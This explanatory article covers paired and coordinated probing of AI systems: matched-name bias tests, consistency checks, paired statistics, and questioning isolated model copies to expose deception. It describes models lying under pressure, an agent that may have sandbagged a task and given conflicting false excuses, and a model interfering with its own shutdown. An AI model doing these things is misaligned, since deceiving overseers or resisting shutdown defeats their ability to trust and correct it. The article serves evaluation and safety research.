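# Coordinated Paired Probing of AI Systems by Multiple Evaluators

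## What coordinated paired probing is

In coordinated paired probing, two or more evaluators plan their tests of an AI system together and compare the results, because the comparison can show something that no single result does. The phrase is not the name of an established method, but researchers, auditors and consumer groups use parts of the practice under other names.

Suppose a shop runs an AI assistant that handles complaints on its website. Two evaluators send it the same agreed message, which says that a parcel came two weeks late and asks what the shop can do about it, but one signs as Daniel and the other as Laura. Both get an apology and a refund of the delivery charge, but only Daniel gets a voucher. Both answers are polite and follow the shop's rules, so a reviewer who saw only one would pass it. The evaluators notice the missing voucher only when they compare the answers.

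For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests for job advice to four language models on behalf of invented candidates. They changed only the first name and pronouns, keeping qualifications, experience and occupation the same. Every model recommended a higher target salary to the men, by between $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) and $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models also ranked parental leave and remote work higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Born and colleagues call the recommendations "individually plausible yet systematically different". A woman who asks for such advice cannot see the answer that an otherwise identical man would have received.

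The difference alone does not establish its cause. Born and colleagues consider the possibility that the models absorbed preferences that women and men do report on average, but they argue that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is still discrimination. One team sent all the queries, so the study used paired queries but had no second evaluator.

### The parts of a test

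A *model* is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. People usually use a model as part of a *system*, which also includes web search, filters, standing instructions from the company and anything else between the user and the model. The two can behave very differently. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT's public web page and to its API, which software developers use to send requests. On average, the two shared only 12.0% of the source websites they displayed. For Google's Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. Some of the difference for ChatGPT may come from the use of different models, since the logged-out web page does not reveal which model is answering. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who tests through the API cannot assume that a customer would get the same answer.

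An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own conversation and memory. Daniel and Laura each talk to a separate instance of the shop's assistant. The *harness* is the software around the model in a test, including its tools, memory and instructions. Testers also use the word for the system that runs the test, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does in its engineering guidance. The same guidance distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and did, from the outcome. Two evaluators who compare results need to know whether they are comparing transcripts or outcomes, because a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

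An *evaluator* is whoever tests the system and reports on it, whether a person, a team, an institution or an automated agent. A *probe* is one planned input, conversation or task that the evaluator gives to the system to see how it behaves. (Researchers who study the inside of models also use "probe" for a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which is something else.)

Many related exercises are called *red-teaming*, which means searching for failures by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. A US executive order of 2023 defined the AI version as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which leaves most of the practical questions open. *Red-Teaming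 for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and the research literature and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. Red-teaming and paired probing can overlap, but they look for different things. A red-teamer keeps changing the attack until the system fails, and one failure is a finding, whereas the shop example involves no failure.

Evaluators also separate what a system can do, its *capability*, from what it tends to do, its *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in almost the same words. The shop's assistant can offer a voucher, since it offered one to Daniel, but we don't yet know when it does so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to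 tasks but is influenced by gender or age when deciding who gets which responsibilities. Testing its skill on cases where those factors play no part would not reveal this problem.

Propensities also need to be measured differently. In the model that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability, but it rises and then falls as a propensity gets stronger, because a tendency can be too weak or too strong for the task. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that avoids all risk takes the first offer and a reckless one takes the last, and both do worse on average than a system with a moderate tolerance for risk, which takes the second.

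Paired probes are mostly a tool for studying propensities, since a tendency is easiest to see when one thing in the situation changes and the behaviour changes with it. They are much weaker as proof that a tendency is absent, because two matching answers rule out very little. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests in general cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

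### Four separate features

In this practice, the evaluators coordinate, and their probes are paired, complementary and timed. A test can have any of these four features without the others.

Probes are *paired* when the evidence comes from comparing their results. In the strict version, called a matched pair, the probes differ in only one chosen factor, as the messages from Daniel and Laura do. A looser version appears in Cloud Security Alliance's *From Declaration to Detection* (2026), an industry body's guide to a library of test questions. It suggests asking a system plainly about itself, for instance about its known biases, and then approaching the same subject indirectly or under pressure to see whether its behaviour matches its claims. An ordinary exam-style benchmark has no pairs, because each answer is marked right or wrong by itself and the score is the number of right answers.

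*Complementary* probes test different parts or conditions of the same behaviour. The ARIA 0.1 pilot, run by the US standards institute NIST, combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in one assessment. Without this kind of planning, testers tend to concentrate on the same areas. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues describe, some evaluators under time pressure kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Extra evaluators would probably have produced similar results.

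Matched probes should differ in only one respect, while complementary probes should overlap as little as possible. These goals conflict, so evaluators who want both kinds have to decide which probes serve which purpose before anyone starts.

*Timed* means that the plan fixes when the probes run relative to each other, either together or in a set order. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API a median of 0.17 seconds after capturing the answer from the web page, so a change in search results was less likely to explain a difference between the answers. Two reports on the same assistant that appear six months apart lack this feature. The company may have replaced the model in the meantime, so any disagreement between the reports may reflect only that update.

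Evaluators are *coordinated* when they agree in advance on who will send what and how they will combine the results. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) describe three options for several auditors who check one decision-making algorithm for bias, each on a different attribute such as gender or race. The auditors can work alone, share the answers to queries they chose separately, or agree on the queries beforehand and share the answers. The third option is coordination in the full sense. Published auditing methods seldom cover coordination. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, treats coordination as organising, distributing and aligning audit activities, and finds it in 6.9% of its corpus, in task lists and lists of requirements.

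An experiment with grocery prices combined most of these features. For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and two partner organisations gathered 437 volunteers, most of them on video calls, for five tests of the delivery service Instacart. In each test, the volunteers filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time, then sent in screenshots of the prices. The researchers dropped more than half of the submissions as incomplete or incorrect, which left 193. Almost three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost anywhere from $3.99 to $4.79.

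The organisers paired the carts, timed the shopping and coordinated the test. It is debatable whether the test was also complementary, since it covered five stores but looked for the same thing in each. It tested a pricing system rather than an assistant, and the volunteers were not a matched pair like Daniel and Laura, because real shoppers differ in many respects at once. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not explain the prices, so Groundwork Collaborative could establish that shoppers saw different prices but not why a particular shopper saw the higher one. This was still enough to lead Instacart to announce in December 2025 that it was ending the programme (Fortune, 2025).

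### Practices that resemble it

Paired probing depends on sending the same prompt many times, because language models use randomness in composing a reply. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should control for the resulting variation, which can be large. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked every shopping question three times, and for 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, some of the answers called a product "the best" and others did not. Repetition measures this variation, but it is not paired probing by itself, because the evaluators change nothing between tries and so cannot learn what the system responds to. Without repetition, though, the two evaluators at the shop cannot tell whether Laura got no voucher because of her name or because the assistant hands out vouchers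 more or less at random.

Coordinated paired probing also differs from having two judges score the same answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses "evaluator" more narrowly, to mean the person or AI system that rates an output. Agreement between such judges is information about the scoring. In preparing the shopping study, for example, three annotators labelled the same 852 user queries as requests for commercial advice or as something else, and all three agreed on 89.3% of them. That figure helps show how clear the category was, but not how a chatbot answers. Two judges who saw only Laura's reply could correctly agree that it was good.

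Two teams may also test the same system with no shared plan, and their results can still be worth combining. De Vos and colleagues found that auditors who pooled their answers afterwards generally got more accurate estimates than auditors who worked alone. Pooling is easy in their setting because every auditor asks one algorithm for the same kind of yes-or-no decision. Tests of AI assistants are rarely so uniform. The red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined differed in which risks they covered, who did the testing and what access the testers had, and the organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the six cases. When two such reports conflict, a reader cannot easily tell whether the system behaved differently or the teams worked differently.

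### Status of the term

A few searches of the web and research preprints in October 2026 found no established protocol called "coordinated paired probing." They may have missed a protocol that is private or has a different name.

Each of the closest existing methods lacks part of coordinated paired probing. The Cloud Security Alliance describes pairing probes but not dividing them among several evaluators. In de Vos and colleagues' work, auditors divide up the queries, but they do so to estimate averages more precisely, not to compare one auditor's results with another's. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) rules out that comparison. Its method for catching dishonest auditors checks each auditor's new reports only against that auditor's own history, so that it doesn't penalise an honest but unusual auditor.

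The evidence on coordinated paired probing therefore comes from methods and exercises that share some of its features, and a finding about one feature may not hold when the features are combined. Coordination, for example, had mixed effects in the analysis by de Vos and colleagues. Sharing answers helped, but extensive agreement on the queries beforehand often made the audits less accurate as the number of auditors grew.

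## What two matched probes show that one cannot

The case for pairing probes rests on a short argument:

1. Some failures of an AI system lie in the relation between its answers, as when it treats two customers differently for no good reason.
2. Each answer in such a failure may be acceptable by itself.
3. An evaluator who sees only one acceptable answer has nothing to object to.

Therefore, only a comparison between answers can expose these failures.

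The conclusion holds only where no rule or known correct answer settles what a single reply should contain. Suppose the shop that gave Daniel a voucher had a written policy of sending one to everyone whose parcel is more than a week late. A reviewer who knew the policy could fault Laura's answer without seeing Daniel's. The conclusion still covers much of what people ask AI assistants for, including advice and recommendations, where many different replies would be fine.

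Matching the two messages rules out different complaints as the reason for a gap in vouchers. The shop could instead compare all the replies that men got last year with all the replies that women got, but the men and women may have complained about different things, and that alone might explain the gap.

### Checking answers without an answer key

Software testers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. A tester usually needs a *test oracle*, a way of knowing the right output for a given input. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs that have no practical oracle. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily check that the route is the shortest. But the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program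 in both directions. If it returns 34 one way and 30 the other, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can also pick a point along the route and run the program from x to that point and from that point to y. The two distances should add up to the original total.

Chen and colleagues call the method *metamorphic testing* because each new test evolves from an earlier one. They were especially interested in tests that a program had passed, which testers normally set aside. In another of their examples, a faulty program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. A search for 25 correctly returns the sixth position, which gives no hint of the fault. But the program fails to find either of the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, because a mistake in the code makes it skip part of the list.

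The method depends on choosing a relation that holds. If the network has one-way links, the distance between two points can differ by direction. Passing the check also proves little, since a program can make the same mistake in both directions.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this idea to AI models whose decisions people cannot easily verify. In one hypothetical example, a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the second chance cannot be lower than the first. At least one forecast must be wrong, although each looks reasonable by itself and nobody can tell in advance which to reject.

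The general rule is that if some inputs stand in a relation P, then the true answers must stand in a relation Q, whatever those answers are. Evaluators then check whether the outputs of the model, f, also stand in that relation:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the World Cup case, P is the fact that winning requires surviving the group stage, and Q is the requirement that the probability of surviving the group stage be at least as high as the probability of winning. A single violation proves that the model made a mistake, but proving that a model never violates the rule is much harder.

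Fluri and colleagues tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board cannot change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations of each one before and after it was rotated or reflected, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. The differences were not due to chance, because the researchers ran Leela in a mode that always gives the same evaluation for the same position.

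How often such failures appear depends on how the evaluators choose the pairs. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's evaluations more inconsistent. This search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. It gives good evidence that failures exist, but its count is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

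They found similar contradictions in language models. GPT-4 predicted sports records that got worse in some later years, which a record cannot do. GPT-3.5-turbo, asked to decide on bail, was sometimes more likely to grant it to a suspect who had committed more crimes. Both models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models fail this way.

The rules of chess guarantee that a rotated position has the same value, whereas the idea in the bail example that extra crimes should not help a suspect is a judgement about how bail ought to work. Nearly everyone would accept that judgement, but other cases are less clear. A man and a woman who ask a chatbot about the symptoms of a heart attack might reasonably get different answers. Evaluators who treat a difference between Daniel's and Laura's answers as a failure therefore have to argue that the difference has no good justification,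 because the comparison alone cannot show this.

### Paired testing for housing discrimination

The best-developed use of matched pairs is in research on discrimination. US fair housing groups have used paired testers to investigate complaints since the 1960s, according to *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), an article from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. The department later began using the method to measure discrimination nationwide, about once a decade.

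Turner, Santos and colleagues ran 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas for *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (2013). Of these, 4,838 were for rentals and 3,209 for sales. In each test, a white tester and a black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same gender and a similar age asked about the same recently advertised home. Both presented themselves as clearly qualified to rent or buy it. Each tester independently recorded what the agent said and which homes the agent showed them.

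In one rental test, the white tester asked to see a two-bedroom apartment, and the agent showed him that apartment and a one-bedroom. Two hours later, the agent's office told the Hispanic tester that nothing was available. A real applicant would have had little reason to doubt this. But someone might have taken both apartments in the meantime, which is one reason evaluators care about the order of their probes.

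Agents rarely refused to meet minority testers. They did tell most groups about fewer homes and show them fewer than equally qualified white testers:

| Group | Rentals agents mentioned | Rentals agents showed | Homes for sale agents mentioned | Homes for sale agents showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black testers | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Hispanic testers | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | no significant difference | no significant difference |
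| Asian testers | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

These figures are averages over many pairs, because a single pair can easily mislead. In about half of the in-person rental visits, one tester heard about more homes than the other, but the advantage did not always go to the white tester. An agent may be busier or more forgetful in one meeting than in the next. Turner and colleagues therefore distinguish two measures. The *gross* measure is the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester. The *net* measure subtracts the share that favoured the minority tester. For the number of rentals mentioned, the net difference between white and black testers was about 9 percentage points.

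Turner and colleagues prefer the net measure because random differences in treatment should favour each side about equally often, so subtracting one side's count from the other's cancels them out. But if some agents consistently favour white applicants and others consistently favour black ones, the subtraction also cancels out some real discrimination. The net figure is therefore a conservative estimate of how much discrimination occurs.

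The choice between gross and net measures can change what readers conclude about discrimination. HUD also describes a study in which researchers emailed landlords 6,833 matched pairs of enquiries, each with one from a heterosexual couple and one from a same-sex couple. Landlords favoured heterosexual couples over gay couples in 15.9% of tests and over lesbian couples in 15.6%. These gross figures are nearly equal, but the net differences were smaller, and only the one for gay couples was statistically significant.

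### Heckman's objection

The economist James Heckman argued in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that when pairs of black and white testers apply for the same jobs, other differences between them can look like discrimination. Researchers can match the testers on age, education and experience, but employers also respond to many other traits that the researchers neither control nor record. Researchers also cannot randomly assign race to a tester, though they can randomly assign a name that suggests race to a written application.

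Testers' expectations may also affect the results. In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark recounts a criticism that Heckman and Peter Siegelman made of some prominent hiring studies. The organisers told testers during training that discrimination was pervasive, which may have led some to behave in interviews in ways that produced the result they expected.

Heckman has a second objection, which would apply even if the two groups of testers were equally good on average. Employers usually make a yes-or-no decision, hiring anyone who seems to exceed some standard. Suppose an employer applies the same standard to everyone and judges applicants by adding what is on their CV to other qualities that the researchers cannot see. These other qualities have the same average in both groups but vary more in one.

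Heckman illustrates this with variances of 1 and 2.25 (standard deviations of 1 and 1.5). If the hiring standard is 0 and every tester has a weak CV worth −2, an applicant needs other qualities worth at least 2 to get the job. About 2.3% of the less varied group have them, compared with 9.1% of the more varied group. If every tester instead has a strong CV worth +2, only applicants with very poor other qualities fail, and the employer hires 97.7% of the less varied group and 90.9% of the more varied one. The researchers' choice of stronger CVs reverses the direction of the apparent discrimination.

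Heckman also thought that the existing studies showed less discrimination than people claimed. His figures for three cities count how often both testers, neither tester or only one of them got the job:

| City | Both | Neither | Only the white tester | Only the black tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago (197 tests) | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 |
| Washington (241 tests) | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 |
| Denver (145 tests) | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 |

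In Chicago and Denver, the two testers got the same result about 86% of the time. Heckman wrote that "only a zealot" could see evidence of pervasive discrimination in these data. But in most of the tests where the results matched, neither person got the job, and those tests show little about whom an employer prefers when it does hire. In Washington, employers hired only the white tester more than three times as often as they hired only the black tester. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, though the unseen differences that Heckman points to still could.

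### How far identical text answers the objection

Researchers responded to the first part of the objection by replacing live testers with written applications. In these *correspondence studies*, two applications can have the same qualifications and differ only in a name that suggests race or sex. Neumark agrees that this removes the influence of individual testers, such as one being more charming or expecting to fail, but says it doesn't remove the problem of unequal variation.

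Evaluators of language models can match their probes even more closely. Born and colleagues changed only the names and pronouns in their requests for job advice, and they knew exactly what text each model received. They could also choose the names, whereas housing researchers cannot change a tester's race. The same approach works for almost anything evaluators can write into a prompt, including whether a situation looks like a test.

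Even so, swapping "Daniel" for "Laura" can change more than the suggested gender, because names can also suggest age, nationality or class. Using many names for each gender makes it less likely that a result depends on one name's other associations. The model must also be able to detect the difference in gender. Messages signed "Alex" and "Sam" might get identical answers because neither name suggests a gender. For the 2012 housing study, Turner and colleagues had independent coders guess each tester's race or ethnicity from their name, voice and photograph. Minority testers whose race or ethnicity the coders could more easily identify experienced more discrimination.

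A model may also assume facts that the message leaves out. If it assumes that Laura has less experience of negotiating than Daniel, it could give her more cautious advice, even though neither message mentions negotiating. Neumark discusses the same possibility for employers, and counts the resulting difference as discrimination too, because US law does not let employers make such assumptions based on race or sex. When the rest of the text is identical, evaluators can therefore tell that the name changed the answer, but not what the model associated with the name.

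In Neumark's model, unequal variation affects yes-or-no decisions but not the average difference in an amount such as a wage. Comparing recommended salaries is therefore safer than comparing refusals. If an AI system's estimates of intent are less certain for one group of users, it might refuse that group more often when a request looks harmless and less often when it looks dangerous, just as the hiring gap reversed with a stronger CV.

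Neumark's remedy is to vary the qualifications as well as the names. If a given qualification counts equally for both groups, researchers can use its effect to estimate how much the unseen qualities vary in each group, and correct for the difference. Evaluators of an AI system could do something similar by writing pairs of requests that range from nearly harmless to nearly certain to be refused. Under the simple model above, a difference in variation alone would make the gap change direction somewhere along this range. If the system refuses one version more often at both ends, the gap must have another cause.

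Turner and colleagues think their study probably understates discrimination, partly because all their testers were clearly qualified. Earlier research had found more discrimination against testers with weaker finances. Similarly, a request that any version of the assistant would answer, or that any version would refuse, shows little about the effect of a name. Borderline requests are more informative, but evaluators should not assume the gap they find there applies to everyone.

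If the evaluators only ask whether the shop treats Daniel and Laura differently, Heckman's objection matters little, because Laura goes without a voucher whatever the reason. The objection becomes serious when they try to explain the difference or predict how the system will treat other customers. Heckman also argued that studies of this kind measure the average firm, while actual discrimination in the labour market depends on the firms at the margin. Similarly, 200 requests invented by evaluators may not resemble the requests that customers send.

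### Direct and indirect questions

The Cloud Security Alliance's library also supports pairs that combine a direct probe about a system's claims with an indirect probe of its behaviour. To study a system's priorities, an evaluator could ask which values it puts first, then have it draft a reply to a customer and see which value the draft favours. Suppose the system claims to put honesty above politeness but writes a polite, misleading reply. The evaluator could not detect this failure from either response alone, because the claim is a good answer by itself and the reply might be acceptable from a system that had not made the claim.

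The first comparison using the library tested Gemini and Claude with 20 probes. A human rater categorized each response as explicit, implicit, evasion, contradiction or null. In five of nine comparisons, direct and indirect probes on the same attribute produced responses in different categories. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that users should treat a developer's claims about a system as hypotheses.

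The conclusion is sensible, but the five divergent comparisons are weak evidence for it, because two responses can fall into different categories and still agree. A system could state explicitly that it values honesty and then show this implicitly in its draft, and the two responses would count as divergent. The exercise was also small, and the article's author rated the responses himself. He marked one answer as a fabrication because Gemini had called itself "Gemini 3 Flash" and he believed that no Gemini 3 had been publicly released. His reason was wrong, since Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

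Direct and indirect questions are also not matched pairs. A question about values and a request for a customer reply differ in length, wording, subject and purpose, so evaluators cannot attribute a difference in behaviour to the directness of the question. The pair can still test a prediction that if the system gives honesty priority, as it claims, its draft reply should not mislead the customer. The more clearly the evaluators state that prediction beforehand, the less room they have to find a contradiction after reading the answers.

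### Why pairs need their own statistics

Once evaluators have many matched pairs, they need to decide whether the differences could be due to chance. Suppose they write 200 requests and send each in two versions, A and B, which differ only in the name. The system refuses or answers as follows:

| | B refused | B answered |
|---|---|---|
| **A refused** | 42 | 18 |
| **A answered** | 5 | 135 |

The system refused version A 60 times (42 + 18) and version B 47 times (42 + 5). The refusal rates were 30% and 23.5%, a difference of 6.5 percentage points.

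An evaluator who ignored the pairing would compare 60 refusals with 47 as if they came from two unrelated sets of 200 requests. A standard test gives a *p-value* of about 0.14, meaning that if the name made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 14% of the time. The conventional threshold is below 5%, so this result is not enough to rule out chance.

The exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test, uses only the 23 pairs in which the system treated the two versions differently. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The system refused only A in 18 of these pairs and only B in 5. The chance of getting five or fewer heads in 23 tosses is about 0.0053, and doubling it to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.011. Analyzed in pairs, the same answers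 provide fairly strong evidence that the name matters.

The two tests disagree because some requests are much more likely to be refused than others. A request for help breaking into a house will be refused under almost any name, and a request for a soup recipe will be answered. If refusals of A and B were independent, the system would have refused both versions in only about 14 of the 200 pairs, but it refused both in 42. An unpaired test has to allow for the chance that A got more of the requests likely to be refused, which is impossible here because A and B got the same requests.

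The arithmetic makes this precise. Score each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0. The variance, which measures how much the scores vary, is 0.210 for A and 0.180 for B. The covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is about 0.140. The variance of the difference between A and B is then:

0.210 + 0.180 − 2 × 0.140 ≈ 0.111

An unpaired test leaves out the last term and uses 0.390, so its margin of error is almost twice as large. It gives a range of −2 to 15 percentage points for the true difference, while the paired analysis gives about 2 to 11. Without pairing, the evaluators would need roughly 700 requests of each version to get the same precision.

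Pairing helps only because the two results in each pair are positively correlated. Suppose the system had again refused A 60 times and B 47 times, but had refused both versions in only 14 pairs. It would then have refused only A in 46 pairs and only B in 33. The paired test would give a p-value of about 0.18, so pairing would no longer offer an advantage.

A low p-value also doesn't show how large or important the difference is, or which of the 18 refusals were due to the name. Some of them probably happened by chance, as the five in the other direction may have. The housing researchers subtracted one group from the other for the same reason. Here the gross measure is 9% of pairs and the net measure is 6.5%.

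The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the evaluators wrote only 20 requests and reworded each of them ten times, the resulting 200 pairs would give much less information than 200 independent ones. The same problem appears in published comparisons between models, where two models' answers to the same question form a pair. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions. Four of the model pairs had too little evidence to meet a common standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% false alarm rate. After accounting for the relation between questions on the same subject, six had too little.

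### Randomness in the answers

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. If the shop's assistant gave vouchers to half of its customers at random, it would give one to Daniel but not to Laura in a quarter of all pairs, even if it had no bias.

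The paired test already allows for randomness in the system's answers, because random differences should go in both directions equally often. The randomness still makes a real difference harder to detect. Evaluators can send each version several times and compare how often the system refuses. They can also remove the randomness by making the software always choose the most likely token. But if customers use the system with the randomness on, the evaluators would be testing something that no customer sees.

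Corvelo Benz and colleagues propose a third solution, *coupled token generation*, which keeps the randomness but shares it between models. In their experiments, the software adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each possible token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Over many tries, this produces each token with the right probability. They run two models on the same prompt with the same random numbers, which in practice means starting both with the same *seed*. If the models assign the same probabilities, they choose the same token, so neither can get a better answer through luck alone.

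This works for the same reason as pairing the 200 requests. For two models with scores R and R′, Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that:

variance of R − R′ with separate randomness = variance of R − R′ with shared randomness + 2 × the covariance of R and R′ with shared randomness

The average difference between the two models is the same whether or not they share random numbers. If they tend to be right on the same questions when sharing, the covariance is positive and the evaluators need fewer answers to measure the difference accurately.

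The researchers compared two Llama models, with about one billion and three billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about computer science. Sharing the randomness gave the same accuracy with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for models that were more alike. It was close to zero for very different models because their scores did not rise and fall together.

Sharing the randomness can also change which model appears to be best. In another experiment, Corvelo Benz and colleagues ranked six models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to another model's on 500 questions from real users. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it ranked joint first when the models used separate randomness, but the original ranked first alone when they shared it. Sharing also raised the number of ties between the two by 24%, because they more often gave equally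 good answers when neither could get a luckier random draw.

The paper suggests that one model's advantage over another in existing rankings may be partly due to chance. This seems right for rankings based on how often a model wins, but the counting method also matters. In the paper's numerical example, three models change order when the randomness is shared. Subtracting each model's losses from its wins gives the same order whether or not the randomness is shared, so part of the disagreement comes from counting wins and ignoring losses.

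These experiments compare two models on one prompt, whereas a matched pair sends two prompts to one model. Sharing the randomness could plausibly help there too, because changing "Daniel" to "Laura" should leave most of the model's probabilities nearly the same, and sharing helped most when the probabilities were similar. But Corvelo Benz and colleagues did not test this, and two long replies may have little in common once they differ in an early word. Their method also requires access to next-token probabilities, which a company's own testers have and outsiders often do not. Evaluators who can only use the shop's chat window would have to send each message many times instead.

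## Questioning separate copies that cannot compare answers

Sending one message to many instances shows how much a system's answers vary. Evaluators can also use separate instances to check a system's account of its own work. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to make its website load faster. The agent reports that no improvement was possible, and the company suspects it hardly tried. Two evaluators each open a copy of the agent's conversation and ask why the attempt failed. One copy gives a plausible explanation, that the server ran out of memory. The other gives a plausible but incompatible one, that the server had plenty of memory and outdated software caused the trouble.

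Evaluators question isolated instances of one model about the same matter and examine any contradictions. The instances cannot pass information to each other during the test. An informal name for this method is *parallel interrogation*.

The two copies need the same history. A fresh copy has no record of the work on the website and can only guess why it failed, so two fresh copies may give different answers even if both are honest. But copies with the same history also read the same log. If the agent has already written a false explanation there, both copies may repeat it, so the evaluators learn more from questions whose answers aren't in the log. They also have to distinguish answers that contradict each other from answers that only differ. If the second copy had mentioned only the outdated software, both answers could have been true.

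### Nanda's suggestion

The suggestion to question separate copies comes from Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that such work will not be enough to show whether an advanced system is deceptive. He then lists some promising methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, including questioning many copies of a model to "look for inconsistencies while they can't coordinate."

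The proposal is only that line, with no procedure or results. Nanda adds that the subject belongs more to AI control (research on using AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy) than to his own expertise. He does not expect any current approach to be highly reliable against systems far more intelligent than people, but he thinks several imperfect methods together can make deception harder and riskier for a model.

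One reader objected that companies work hard to make their models sound friendly, so a commercial model's answers may reveal less than a research model's. Nanda replied that he had chosen ideas that could work despite this. Questioning separate copies is a reasonable candidate, because training a model to sound friendly does not by itself give its copies the same false story.

### What a contradiction can mean

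Two copies can contradict each other because one is lying, one has made a mistake, or the software draws words at random. Evaluators looking for lies need to rule out the other two causes.

They also need a definition of a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting sabotage and deception, looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. This definition excludes misleading statements that are true, and it does not require any intention to deceive. It does require evidence of what the model believes, which is hard to establish in general, so the study accepts only certain kinds of evidence, such as good results in training that the model could not have achieved without learning the fact in question.

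*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) infers a model's beliefs from its answers to neutral questions. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact three times without that pressure. If the neutral answers agree and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the model has lied. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief, so random variation does not count as lying. They measure accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answers with the truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure is honest but mistaken.

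The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples in six categories, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In one category, the model continues a draft that already contains falsehoods, and another tests whether it invents or alters statistics. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B was honest in 53.6% of cases, and that adjusting the model's internal activations raised this to as much as 81.2%. The remaining answers may not all have been lies, because the benchmark also has categories for evasive answers and for questions on which the model has no belief.

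*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to label some of its examples. In one setting, a user states a harmful purpose, and the model lies if it chooses a different answer than it does under neutral conditions.

A change under pressure can still come from a misunderstanding. Nanda described such a case to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025. A model working through some maths problems interfered with an attempt to shut it down, which looked like resistance to human control. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the task. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped interfering, and Nanda concluded that it was "just confused."

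Some contradictions are systematic but are not lies. In the same interview, Nanda recounted a study of questions that compare two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium. When the researchers reversed the order of the two, models sometimes gave systematically inconsistent answers, with reasoning that never mentioned the order. Repeating each version would not remove this effect. Two evaluators who worded the same question differently could easily mistake the inconsistency for a lie, which is a reason to give every copy exactly the same wording at least once.

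### Two provers and an impossible colouring

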